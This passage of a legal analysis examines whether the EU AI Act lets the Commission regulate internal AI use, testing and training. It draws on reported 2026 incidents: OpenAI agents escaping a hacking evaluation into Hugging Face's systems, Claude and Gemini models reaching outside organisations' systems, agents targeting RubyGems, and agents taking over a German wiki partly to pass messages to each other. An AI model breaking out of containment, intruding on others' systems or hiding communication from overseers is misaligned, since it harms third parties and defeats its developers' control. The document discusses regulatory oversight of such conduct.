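Pistillo reads the research exemption narrowly, so that a model the company also plans to sell does not have research as its *sole* purpose. Recital 25 also provides that other AI systems used to conduct research remain subject to the Act, so an ordinary coding agent is not exempt just because researchers use it.

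The harder case is a model that a laboratory builds only for its research staff and never intends to sell. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which similarly distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves a production process, and can take place in a full-scale factory.

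Pistillo derives two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. A model that researchers train to deceive, so that they can study deception in a closed environment, would probably count as science. So would a small model that they train in order to study its internal workings. Work on making chips run more efficiently during training, or on reinforcement learning methods that patch vulnerabilities in current AI systems, would count as product development. An internal agent that speeds up development of the next commercial model also counts as product development.

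Pistillo does not claim that the comparison with REACH is conclusive. Some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous, so scale alone is a poor test. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a laboratory might discover a learning method out of curiosity and build its next product on it a year later. The preamble to the EU's data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded research. A company would certainly cite this, although that law regulates how researchers use personal data and does not fully exempt them.

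Article 2(6) is also uncertain because it refers to systems *or* models. If a laboratory builds a general-purpose model into a system that it uses only for research, Pistillo thinks the "or" could mean that excluding the system also excludes the model. That would make the exclusion much easier to use. But Pistillo generally reads the article as a narrow exception, and a court that did the same would probably require the model itself to have been built for science.

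Article 2(8) is a smaller obstacle for Pistillo, who reads it as covering only work on a model before anyone uses it, inside or outside the company. On that reading, the article protects a laboratory while it builds a model, but not when it later uses that model to build another.

The company could still call the internal use "testing", which the exemption in Article 2(8) covers. Companies often give staff an unfinished product to find its faults. The Blue Guide dates entry into service from the first use of a product for its intended purpose, which is a sensible way to distinguish use from testing. An engineer who gives the agent last year's experiments to see whether it can reproduce them is testing it, while one who relies on it to plan and launch tonight's experiments is using it, even if the company also records its mistakes. It would be hard to believe that hundreds of employees who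 had depended on the agent for months were all testing it.

### The AI Office's powers over systems

Because the model's status is uncertain, the Commission might prefer to act against the AI system built on it. Article 75, as amended in 2026, puts the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. A research agent that a laboratory runs on its own model fits that description well if staff in the EU use it.

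The office could then carry out inspections, issue orders and impose daily penalties, which it cannot do for models. However, these powers are for enforcing the Act's rules for systems, and few of those rules apply to an agent that writes code and runs experiments. The Act does not ban such an agent, and its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and policing. Article 82 lets the authorities act against a system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous, though only if it is high-risk.

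The agent could become high-risk if the company also used it to rate its engineers' performance or to assign them work according to their behaviour, because the list includes both uses. Even then, the rules for high-risk systems, which the amendment postponed, would cover matters such as data quality and human oversight of that use, and would not give the office a reason to stop the company from training another model.

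The AI Office therefore has stronger powers over the agent than over the model, even though few rules apply to the agent and the model is subject to demanding duties. It probably cannot inspect an office under the rules for systems in order to look for breaches of Article 55. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for a different purpose, but may open a new investigation into something it happens to find. If the same applied here, an inspection of the agent could lead to a formal request for information about the model.

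### Staff in Dublin and San Francisco

In one hypothetical case, a Californian company has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and has not released it anywhere. It has built the model into an agent that plans small training experiments, writes the code for them and launches them on chips in Texas. Fifty employees in Dublin and 450 in San Francisco use the agent. The company uses the results to develop its next flagship model, whose large pre-training run has already begun.

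The Commission's best argument is that staff in Dublin use the agent. If they work for an Irish subsidiary, the parent has supplied the agent to a separate company, which uses it as a deployer, so the Commission may not need to rely on the words "own use". If they work for a branch, the company's own use in the EU should be enough. The location of the chips probably matters little, as it does when a company sells API access. Under Recital 97, the model would then count as placed on the market. Because it carries systemic risk, the exception for internal processes would not help the company.

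If the company had never given Dublin access, the Commission would have very little to rely on. The company would not have put the agent into service in the EU, and the agent would have no deployer there. If San Francisco sent the experimental results to Dublin, Article 2(1)(c) might cover the agent because its output was used in the EU. But under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market only if the provider makes the system available on the market or puts it into service, and the Act defines both by reference to the EU. Using an output in Dublin would therefore not bring the model under Article 55.

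The day after the enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is true of the model in this example only if its use in Dublin counts as placing it on the market, or if a court accepts that the Commission's powers apply throughout training.

If the Commission succeeded on that point, it could fairly easily request that the company stop using the model in Dublin. A recall under Article 93 would mean cutting off the Irish staff's access to the model, and on a literal reading the Commission would not need to evaluate the model first.

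Use of the model in San Francisco is harder to stop, because a recall from the EU market does not obviously extend to an office in California. The Commission would have to request a mitigation measure instead, which requires an evaluation and a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It might have such a concern, since a model that escaped from a job launched in San Francisco could attack a hospital in Lyon. But the company would offer milder measures, such as having an engineer approve every job before it starts.

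A ban on using the agent to work on its successor would be easier to justify than a ban on all internal use. The industry's own Code of Practice treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and the narrower ban would address that risk. Staff could still use the agent for other work.

The place of use also determines how much an order would slow the successor. Suppose the company needs 7,800 small experiments to settle the design of the successor's post-training. With the agent it runs 300 a week, and without it only 100. If each employee contributes equally to the extra 200, Dublin accounts for 10% of them, or 20 a week:

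- with the agent in both offices, 7,800 ÷ 300 = 26 weeks;
- with the agent in San Francisco only, 7,800 ÷ 280 = about 28 weeks;
- without the agent, 7,800 ÷ 100 = 78 weeks.

An order limited to Dublin would delay the company by about two weeks, and the company could avoid even that by moving the work to California. An order covering both offices would delay it by a year. The real effect would probably be smaller, because engineers would find other tools, and a shortage of chips may limit experiments as much as a shortage of people to design them.

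Whether the Commission could order an end to training depends on which training it wanted to stop. The agent's small experiments fall outside even the Commission's own definition of a model's lifecycle, which starts with a large pre-training run. The successor's pre-training run develops a new model that nobody has used yet, and use of the older model in Dublin does not count as use of the new one. To stop that run, the Commission would need the same disputed power over training before release that it would need for any other new model.

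The Commission would have a better chance if the company were still training the same model its staff use. Suppose the company runs reinforcement learning on that model every night and gives staff the improved version each morning. If the use in Dublin counts as placing the model on the market, the nightly runs are further training of a marketed model, and the Commission could argue for a short pause, as it could with a model on sale. The company could respond by ending Dublin's access and continuing the training for San Francisco alone. That would raise the same dispute as when a company withdraws a model from the EU market and keeps training it.

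## The Hugging Face break-in: models that left a test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Commission says the AI Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, but that rule is hard to find in the Act. The Commission has a better argument about one of the models, because it was probably already on sale in the EU. Neither argument would let the Commission stop a training run that has harmed nobody.

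Only a few facts matter legally. The evaluation began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models generated the more than 700 agents that took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July. The other was the internal research model that OpenAI says had the broadest confirmed role. OpenAI had meant the agents to stay inside a closed environment.

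Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test. In each case, the first legal question is whether the model was already on the EU market when it left the test environment.

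### Whether GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market

OpenAI released Sol two days before the attack began. European customers could very probably use it from the first day, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and API access throughout the EU. This has not been publicly confirmed, however, and OpenAI has occasionally launched a product later in Europe than elsewhere, as it did with its video generator Sora in December 2024. One European customer with API access is enough to place a model on the market.

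If Sol was on the market, Article 2(8) gives OpenAI little help with that model, because it excludes only testing done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI already had duties for Sol under Article 55, including mitigating systemic risks. Running hacking tests in an environment the model can't escape seems a fairly basic part of that.

OpenAI could object that it was testing a different version from the one on sale, since laboratories often switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. Under the Guidelines, both versions would count as one model. A court might not follow the Guidelines in every case, but removing a filter changes a model much less than months of extra training, so this objection looks weak. OpenAI could also point out that the internal model did more of the damage. That would affect how serious any breach involving Sol was, but Sol would still fall under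 the Act.

Sol's release does not bring the internal model under the Act. To reach that model, the Commission would have to make one of two more contested arguments: that use by staff in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, or that the Commission's powers apply throughout development. But Sol's release does help the Commission get information about the internal model. Article 91 lets it demand the information it needs to assess OpenAI's compliance, and it can hardly assess Sol's part in a joint attack without knowing what the internal model did.

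The Commission would have difficulty justifying a fine for the attack itself, which ended on 13 July, because its power to fine model providers began only on 2 August. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and no fine applied in July. The EU courts apply the same principle to fines on companies. The Commission could argue that Article 101 had been public since 2024, so OpenAI knew that fines were coming. It would be safer to focus on anything that continued after 2 August, for example if OpenAI had still not secured a test environment.

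### What the Commission said in October

In September, the Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run. Its October statements, which were about when it would enforce the Act, were more cautious.

In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express on 6 October, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law could be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase". He said the provider must experience a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, and gave cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse as examples.

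Eight days later, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), Luca Bertuzzi raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico reproduced the official's answer in Italian.

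Regnier stressed that enforcement can start in the testing phase, while the official stressed that it normally does not. Regnier's statement should carry more weight because he spoke on the record. But under both statements, enforcement depends on an escape that affects the EU, and neither speaker claimed a power over models that stay in their test environment.

These statements can be reconciled with the one from September. Providers would owe their duties from the start of pre-training, but the Commission would wait to enforce them until the model reached the market or escaped and did damage in the EU. This would add a second trigger to deferred enforcement. The Commission has not set out the position in this form or identified the article that contains the second trigger.

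Regnier was rejecting a claim by four members of the European Parliament that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". One of them was Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, so the claim is some evidence, though not very strong, of what the negotiators thought they had agreed. The four were arguing for new liability rules and had a reason to emphasise gaps in the existing ones.

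Some lawyers agree with the four members. According to Punto Informatico, they say the Act applies only to models already on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they rely on the Act's research exemption. Pandit, the researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and noted that the recent incidents happened during testing. His view is close to deferred enforcement without the Commission's second trigger.

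### Testing in real-world conditions

Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion for research, testing and development does not cover "testing in real world conditions". At first this seems to solve the Commission's problem. The agents attacked a real company, so perhaps OpenAI's test had become a real-world test.

The definition in Article 3(57) makes this difficult. It covers the temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The tester must also aim to gather reliable data and check whether the system conforms to the Act. A typical example would be a company testing new recruitment software on real job applicants for three months before launching it.

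OpenAI's evaluation fits almost none of this definition. The company ran it in a simulated environment to measure how well the models could hack, not whether they complied with the Act. The definition also refers to systems, not models, although a model that runs as an agent is probably part of a system. The biggest difficulty for the Commission is that the test must be carried out "with a view to" gathering data, and nobody runs a test in order to gather data from an accident.

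The Commission's best reply is that this result rewards carelessness. A company that openly plans a real-world test has to follow the Act's rules on such tests, while a company whose laboratory test reaches the real world by mistake would have no rules to follow. This is a real defect, but a court would have to ignore much of the definition to fix it and would probably leave that to the legislature.

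Winning this point would not gain the Commission much, because the sentence on real-world testing only removes the exclusion. The Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the internal model, and for models Article 2(1)(a) requires placing on the market. Article 3(57) provides that real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, as long as the tester meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60. The Commission could argue that a test which meets none of those conditions does count, but losing this protection does not mean that the company has supplied anything to anyone.

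The rules on real-world tests are also relevant to whether the Commission can stop training, because they expressly require providers to stop a test in some circumstances. If a serious incident happens during a real-world test of a high-risk system, Article 60(7) requires the provider to take immediate mitigation measures or, "failing that", to suspend the test until it has done so, or end it. National authorities can also order a suspension under Article 76.

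These provisions do not apply to general-purpose models as such, but a company could use them in a dispute about what counts as "mitigation measures" under Article 93. Under Article 60(7), suspension follows when mitigation has failed, which suggests that the two are different and that the legislature wrote an explicit power to suspend when it wanted one. The Commission could answer that Article 60(7) also shows why a pause makes sense, since it lasts only until the provider has dealt with the risk. On balance, the comparison helps the company, but it does not settle what "mitigation" means for a model already on sale.

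### Whether an effect on the market can replace a release

The Commission's second trigger therefore has to rest on the effect itself. The closest wording in the Act is in Article 3(65), which defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market. But that definition only determines which risks a provider has to deal with. For the Act to cover a model, someone has to supply it, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face.

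The maker's choices also matter under other EU product law. Gori, the legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. In *Veedfald* (2001), a case on the previous version of that directive, the Court of Justice accepted that the law did not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture was complete. An unfinished model that escapes from a test is a fairly close parallel. Gori doubts that "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough for an AI company, and suggests that regulators might look at what the company did to prevent the escape. That rule would be sensible but would need a legal basis.

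Competition law is more useful to the Commission. In *Intel* (2017), the Court accepted that the Commission can apply the EU's competition rules to conduct outside the EU that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The Commission could argue that an AI attack launched from Texas should be treated the same way. But the competition rules themselves prohibit conduct because of its effect on trade and competition in the internal market. *Intel* settled how far abroad those rules apply, and it does not allow an authority to replace the test that the legislature wrote into a different law.

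The official's statement might instead mean that an escape ends the "testing". Breaking into another company's servers is not testing in any ordinary sense, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) would no longer apply. This is probably the best defence of the statement, but it has the same problem as the argument about real-world tests, since ending the exclusion does not place the model on the market.

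It is also unclear how large the effect has to be. Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris and many European users. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, but that the break-in did not affect other models, datasets or software packages that customers use. Punto Informatico reports that European websites were among the targets in the wider series of incidents. If a break-in at any company with European customers counts as an effect on the EU market, nearly every serious escape will qualify, but the Hugging Face case may not if the Commission has to show measurable economic harm in the EU.

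Relying on the escape to make the Act apply would also make it difficult for the Commission to fine OpenAI. If the Act applied only from the moment of escape, OpenAI had no duty under it to keep the internal model contained beforehand, and the Commission could not punish it for failing to do so. If OpenAI did have that duty, the Commission does not need the escape to make the Act apply.

The October statements make more sense as a description of the Commission's priorities. Any authority can limit itself to cases where someone has been hurt, but leaving most tests alone does not give it legal power over the others. A court would probably not accept an effect on the market in place of a release, and would be much more comfortable deciding the Hugging Face case on the basis of Sol.

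### A training run that has harmed nobody

Agents in reinforcement learning, like those in evaluations of this kind, attempt tasks inside an environment that is supposed to be closed. Escapes can therefore happen in training too, and The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that OpenAI is still investigating what its agents did during training.

In this example, the company from the earlier cases is training a model it has not yet released. In the second month of the run, some agents get out of their environment and reach the company's email server. An engineer notices within an hour and disconnects them. The run continues, and the engineers expect agents to get out again.

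Under either of the October statements, the Commission would not act. The model has affected nobody in the EU, so the condition for enforcement is not met. In the Commission's view, the company may be breaching its duty to mitigate systemic risk, but the Commission would have to wait for the model's release or a worse escape.

If the agents broke into a Dutch web-hosting company a week later and deleted its customers' files, the Commission would say that the Act now applied. It could then evaluate the model and perhaps request mitigation. The October statements could lead to a request to pause training only in this way, after someone in the EU has been harmed.

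Even then, the Commission would be late. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents had probably carried it out. The Commission cannot start an evaluation before it knows there is something to evaluate, and the evaluation takes time.

It is also unclear how long the Act would continue to apply. If the company repairs the environment and resumes the run, the model is back in closed testing, where the official said the Commission would not apply the rules. The Commission might say that a model that has affected the market stays under the Act for the rest of its lifecycle. That reading would let it supervise later post-training of the same model, but would not cover a new model from a new pre-training run, even if the company used the same faulty environment.

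Under this position, a company whose agents reach a server in Rotterdam comes under the Commission's powers, but a company with equally bad security whose agents reach a server in Ohio probably does not. Continuing the training run is equally dangerous in both cases, so the server's location is a poor basis for deciding when to step in if the aim is to prevent loss of control.

### Reporting serious incidents

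The Commission relies heavily on companies to report escapes. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies' serious incident reports under Article 55(1)(c) must also cover possible corrective measures. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI's reporting of the Hugging Face break-in is therefore not good evidence that it accepts that the Act applies to unreleased models.

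The Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49). DLA Piper (2025) summarises it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

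DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. The Hugging Face break-in does not fit them easily, because a company that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face recovered. The Commission would have to argue that damaging computer systems or stealing data counts as serious harm to property.

The Code of Practice fits better because it has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches. Signatories must report these breaches within five days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, OpenAI had until 25 July. Reuters reported that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both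 informed them before the incidents became public, but the officials did not give dates. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians also conclude that the break-in was reportable.

The RubyGems incident is more doubtful. RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software written in Ruby. The Brussels Times reports that Ruby Central, which runs it, suspended new registrations for four days from 12 May 2026 and removed more than 500 malicious files. In September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

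A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. This is not yet a finding that OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

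OpenAI has several possible defences. A four-day halt to new registrations is a nuisance, but not irreversible. If OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until the researchers published their findings, its time to report had barely begun. And if the agents ran on unreleased models, OpenAI could say that Article 55 did not apply to them.

The last defence would damage the Commission most if it succeeded, because companies would have no duty to report what goes wrong in training before a model's release. The Commission would usually learn about dangerous training runs from the press, whistleblowers or the victims.

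A third OpenAI incident shows how unclear the duty to report is in practice. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it over two months, partly to pass messages to each other. OpenAI treated this as misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by a model, but had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm on the wiki, so none of the Code's reporting deadlines clearly applies.

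Press reports contradict each other on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had reported it but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. Both outlets seem to rely on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them has probably misunderstood him.

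### How far the inquiry has got

The Commission began by sending general requests for information to model providers in August 2026. Virkkunen said in a dpa interview of 9 October, published in Rhein-Zeitung as *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting the same day, which the Commission says covered loss of control, how well developers can monitor their models, and recursive self-improvement.

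The October press coverage made the inquiry sound more advanced than it was. Constantin, following Euronews, wrote that the Commission was investigating both companies and had sent them requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. But in the Dublin speech that prompted the coverage, Virkkunen named neither company, and the requests she described were about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the August letters. So it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received separate questions about the incidents by then.

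OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions from the AI Office on Friday 6 November, and Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists about them the following week. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them happened in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies changed their practices afterwards. Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

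The question of which models were involved matters most for the legal dispute. If released models took part in most of the incidents, the Commission can rely on its ordinary powers and avoid the argument about testing. If the models were mostly unreleased, it will have to defend its October position or take no action on the incidents.

Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture, partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The replies to the August requests had arrived, and the AI Office was analysing them.

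ECO reports that she described requests for information as the first step and said that opening investigations was also possible. On 24 November, Uuk said the Commission was still gathering information. It had not announced an evaluation of any OpenAI or Anthropic model over the incidents, opened proceedings for a fine or asked either company to change how it trains its models.

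## Claude Mythos: a US model the Commission waited months to test

In September 2026, the EU gained access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to approved organisations. Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model five months earlier. For most of that time the Commission had no power to demand access, and it is still unclear whether or when Mythos reached the EU market. The Commission's power over training in the United States is similarly limited. It can put a company's European sales at risk, but it cannot stop a US training run if the company is willing to lose those sales.

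### From April to September

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model is general-purpose, but Anthropic thought it was so good at finding software flaws that other companies needed time to prepare. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to repair their own code. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic set a price for using the model and offered up to $100 million in free credits.

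The UK's AI Security Institute published its own test results for Claude Mythos within six days, according to *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026). EU authorities had almost no insight into the model, The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. By early May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the model.

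Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, citing CNBC, adds that the US government wanted to preserve America's lead in AI. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might have wanted the best testers and the lowest risk of leaks, and that the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the AI Office.

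In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos, but they then argued for months about the terms, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that one open question was how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while ENISA used the model.

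On 12 June the US government formally ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model sold to the public, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Two days later the Commission objected that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

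In late June, Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of government-approved organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could use Mythos. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. According to Business Standard, the agreement did not include the newer Mythos 5.1.

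In October, AFP wrote in a report carried by The New Indian Express that it had taken the EU months to test Mythos "following US export control orders". The orders explain only part of the delay. Anthropic had announced Mythos 66 days before the June directive, which was in force for 18 of the 156 days between the announcement and the Commission's confirmation. Anthropic's caution, informal American opposition and the dispute over terms probably account for most of the rest.

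### Whether Mythos was on the EU market

The Commission could not demand access until its enforcement powers began on 2 August. Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) said in May that the Commission expected these powers to let it demand access to models like Mythos. The powers allow this only for models the Act covers.

Anthropic's location in California does not exempt it from the AI Act. Article 2(1)(a), as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* page, applies to providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located" in the EU. It covers the provider of a model only if the provider has placed that model on the EU market.

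In April, most of the organisations with access to Mythos were American. But if JPMorganChase let engineers in Frankfurt use it, Anthropic had arguably supplied the model for use in the EU. Anthropic could answer that its customer was an American bank, which it had not authorised to use the model in Germany.

The case became stronger on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the countries, but a single organisation in a member state would probably be enough. ENISA's own access is much weaker evidence. Giving a public agency access to a model for testing hardly looks like a commercial activity, and companies would stop offering such access if it counted as a release.

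CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, written in the spring, suggests that Anthropic could rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before release. This seems doubtful for Project Glasswing, because its partners were using Mythos Preview for its intended purpose, even though Anthropic called it a "research preview". By June, they had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software.

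Farrell takes the broader view that the Act applies, from pre-training onward, to any model planned for the EU market. Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this kind to all its customers, so on his view the Act covered Mythos before anyone outside the company used it. He relies on the same disputed reading of the model's lifecycle as the Commission.

The Commission would have an easier argument with Fable 5, because Anthropic sold it to the public, including in Europe. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same pre-training run, the Guidelines would treat them as one model, and the Commission could have asked from August onwards to evaluate Mythos.

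The Commission instead obtained access by agreement, for ENISA rather than the AI Office. Its spokesman, Regnier, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". If ENISA finds something alarming, the AI Office will still have to do its own evaluation of the model.

### Output and resale

CMS also asks whether the Act would cover a model if its developer blocks it in the EU but someone uses it to hack European computers. The rule on output in Article 2(1)(c) concerns only systems, so it would not impose the duties in Article 55 on the model's developer, even if a stolen password counts as output.

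The provision may not cover the system either. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* explains that the provision's drafters wanted to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing the results back. The Commission's guidelines on transparency add that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself trigger the Act's obligations. A burglary that violates the developer's terms of use is clearly unauthorised, although Slaughter and May warn that terms of use alone may not be enough to protect a provider.

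Resale is a more realistic way for a foreign model to come under the Act. Suppose an American security company builds Mythos into a scanner and sells the scanner in Munich. Under the Guidelines, as Freshfields summarise them, Anthropic would generally be the provider of the model. But if Anthropic had clearly excluded use in the EU, the security company would become the model's provider. The Commission could then ask the security company to mitigate risks from a training run that the company does not control and may know nothing about.

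### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its duties. It must also keep the documentation for ten years and give the AI Office information on request. The office may write to the representative instead of the provider.

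This gives the Commission a contact in Europe, but not one who can stop a training run. Article 101 allows fines on providers and does not mention their representatives. The most useful rule may be that a representative must end its mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations, and must tell the AI Office why. A representative in Dublin who learns that engineers in Texas have ignored a serious risk could therefore become a source of information for the AI Office. But a company that has never sold a general-purpose model in the EU does not need to appoint a representative.

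### Effects in Europe of training in Texas

The "qualified effects" test from *Intel* might seem to offer the Commission a wider claim. The test is whether conduct abroad has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Intel had paid the Chinese company Lenovo to delay laptops containing a rival's chips, and argued that deals about chips delivered in China were outside the EU's jurisdiction. The Court of Justice rejected that argument, holding that probable effects were enough and looking at Intel's strategy as a whole.

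Some training runs might pass this test. If agents have already escaped from a run several times, the company can foresee that they may attack European computers. The effect is harder to call immediate if the harm depends on a later decision to release the model or on a criminal who misuses it.

But even then, *Intel* would not bring an unreleased model under the Act, just as it does not bring in a model that escapes from testing.

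*Air Transport Association of America* (2011) is more useful to the Commission once a model is on sale. American airlines objected to an EU scheme that charged them for emissions from whole flights to and from Europe, including the part over the Atlantic. The Court upheld the scheme, reasoning that the EU could set conditions for airlines that chose to use its airports. By the same reasoning, the EU could make selling a model in Europe conditional on how the company trains it in Texas. A company could still argue that the Act contains no condition about stopping a training run, but it would struggle to argue that the EU could never impose one.

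### Comply, contest, pay or leave

Suppose an American company has a turnover of €20 billion, €3 billion of it from the EU. It is running reinforcement learning in Texas on a model it already sells in Europe. After an evaluation, the Commission requests a three-month pause, which the company expects to cost €1 billion.

If the company complies, it keeps its European customers. The Commission then has to check that the chips have stopped. It can demand records and access to the model, but it cannot send inspectors to Texas without American consent. It would probably prefer binding commitments that let an outside auditor check this.

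If the company contests the request, it has two months to bring a case before the General Court. A judgment would probably take more than a year, and the training run would finish long before then. The Commission can begin proceedings for a fine in the meantime. If the company is wrong about the law, it will have to pay a fine for refusing, but the Commission will not have prevented the training.

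The company could also refuse and pay a fine of at most €600 million, which is less than the pause would cost. The Commission can enforce a fine through the courts of the member states, for example against the company's European bank accounts or money that European customers owe it. American courts traditionally do not enforce foreign fines, so collection is much harder if the company has no assets in Europe.

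Paying the fine would not end the dispute, because the Commission could next request the model's withdrawal from the EU. The Commission cannot switch off an API itself, and the company could refuse this request too, but it would risk another fine. European banks and public bodies might also hesitate to buy a model that the Commission wanted off the market. Losing €3 billion of sales a year is a much greater threat than a single €600 million fine. If the company believed the Commission could cause that loss, it would see the €1 billion pause as the cheaper option.

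If the company expects the pause to cost it €10 billion because a competitor would overtake it, it may instead prefer to leave the EU market and finish the run. The Commission could still seek fines for breaches committed before the company left, but could no longer threaten its future sales there. To leave properly, the company would also have to exclude European use in its contracts with resellers and end access for its own staff in the EU.

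It would be cheaper for a company to keep selling its old model in Europe and withhold only the new one. European customers had a similar experience with Mythos, although Anthropic wasn't trying to avoid EU law. The Commission would keep its powers over the old model and could request that the company withdraw it, but it might struggle to justify this as a proportionate response to the training of a different model.

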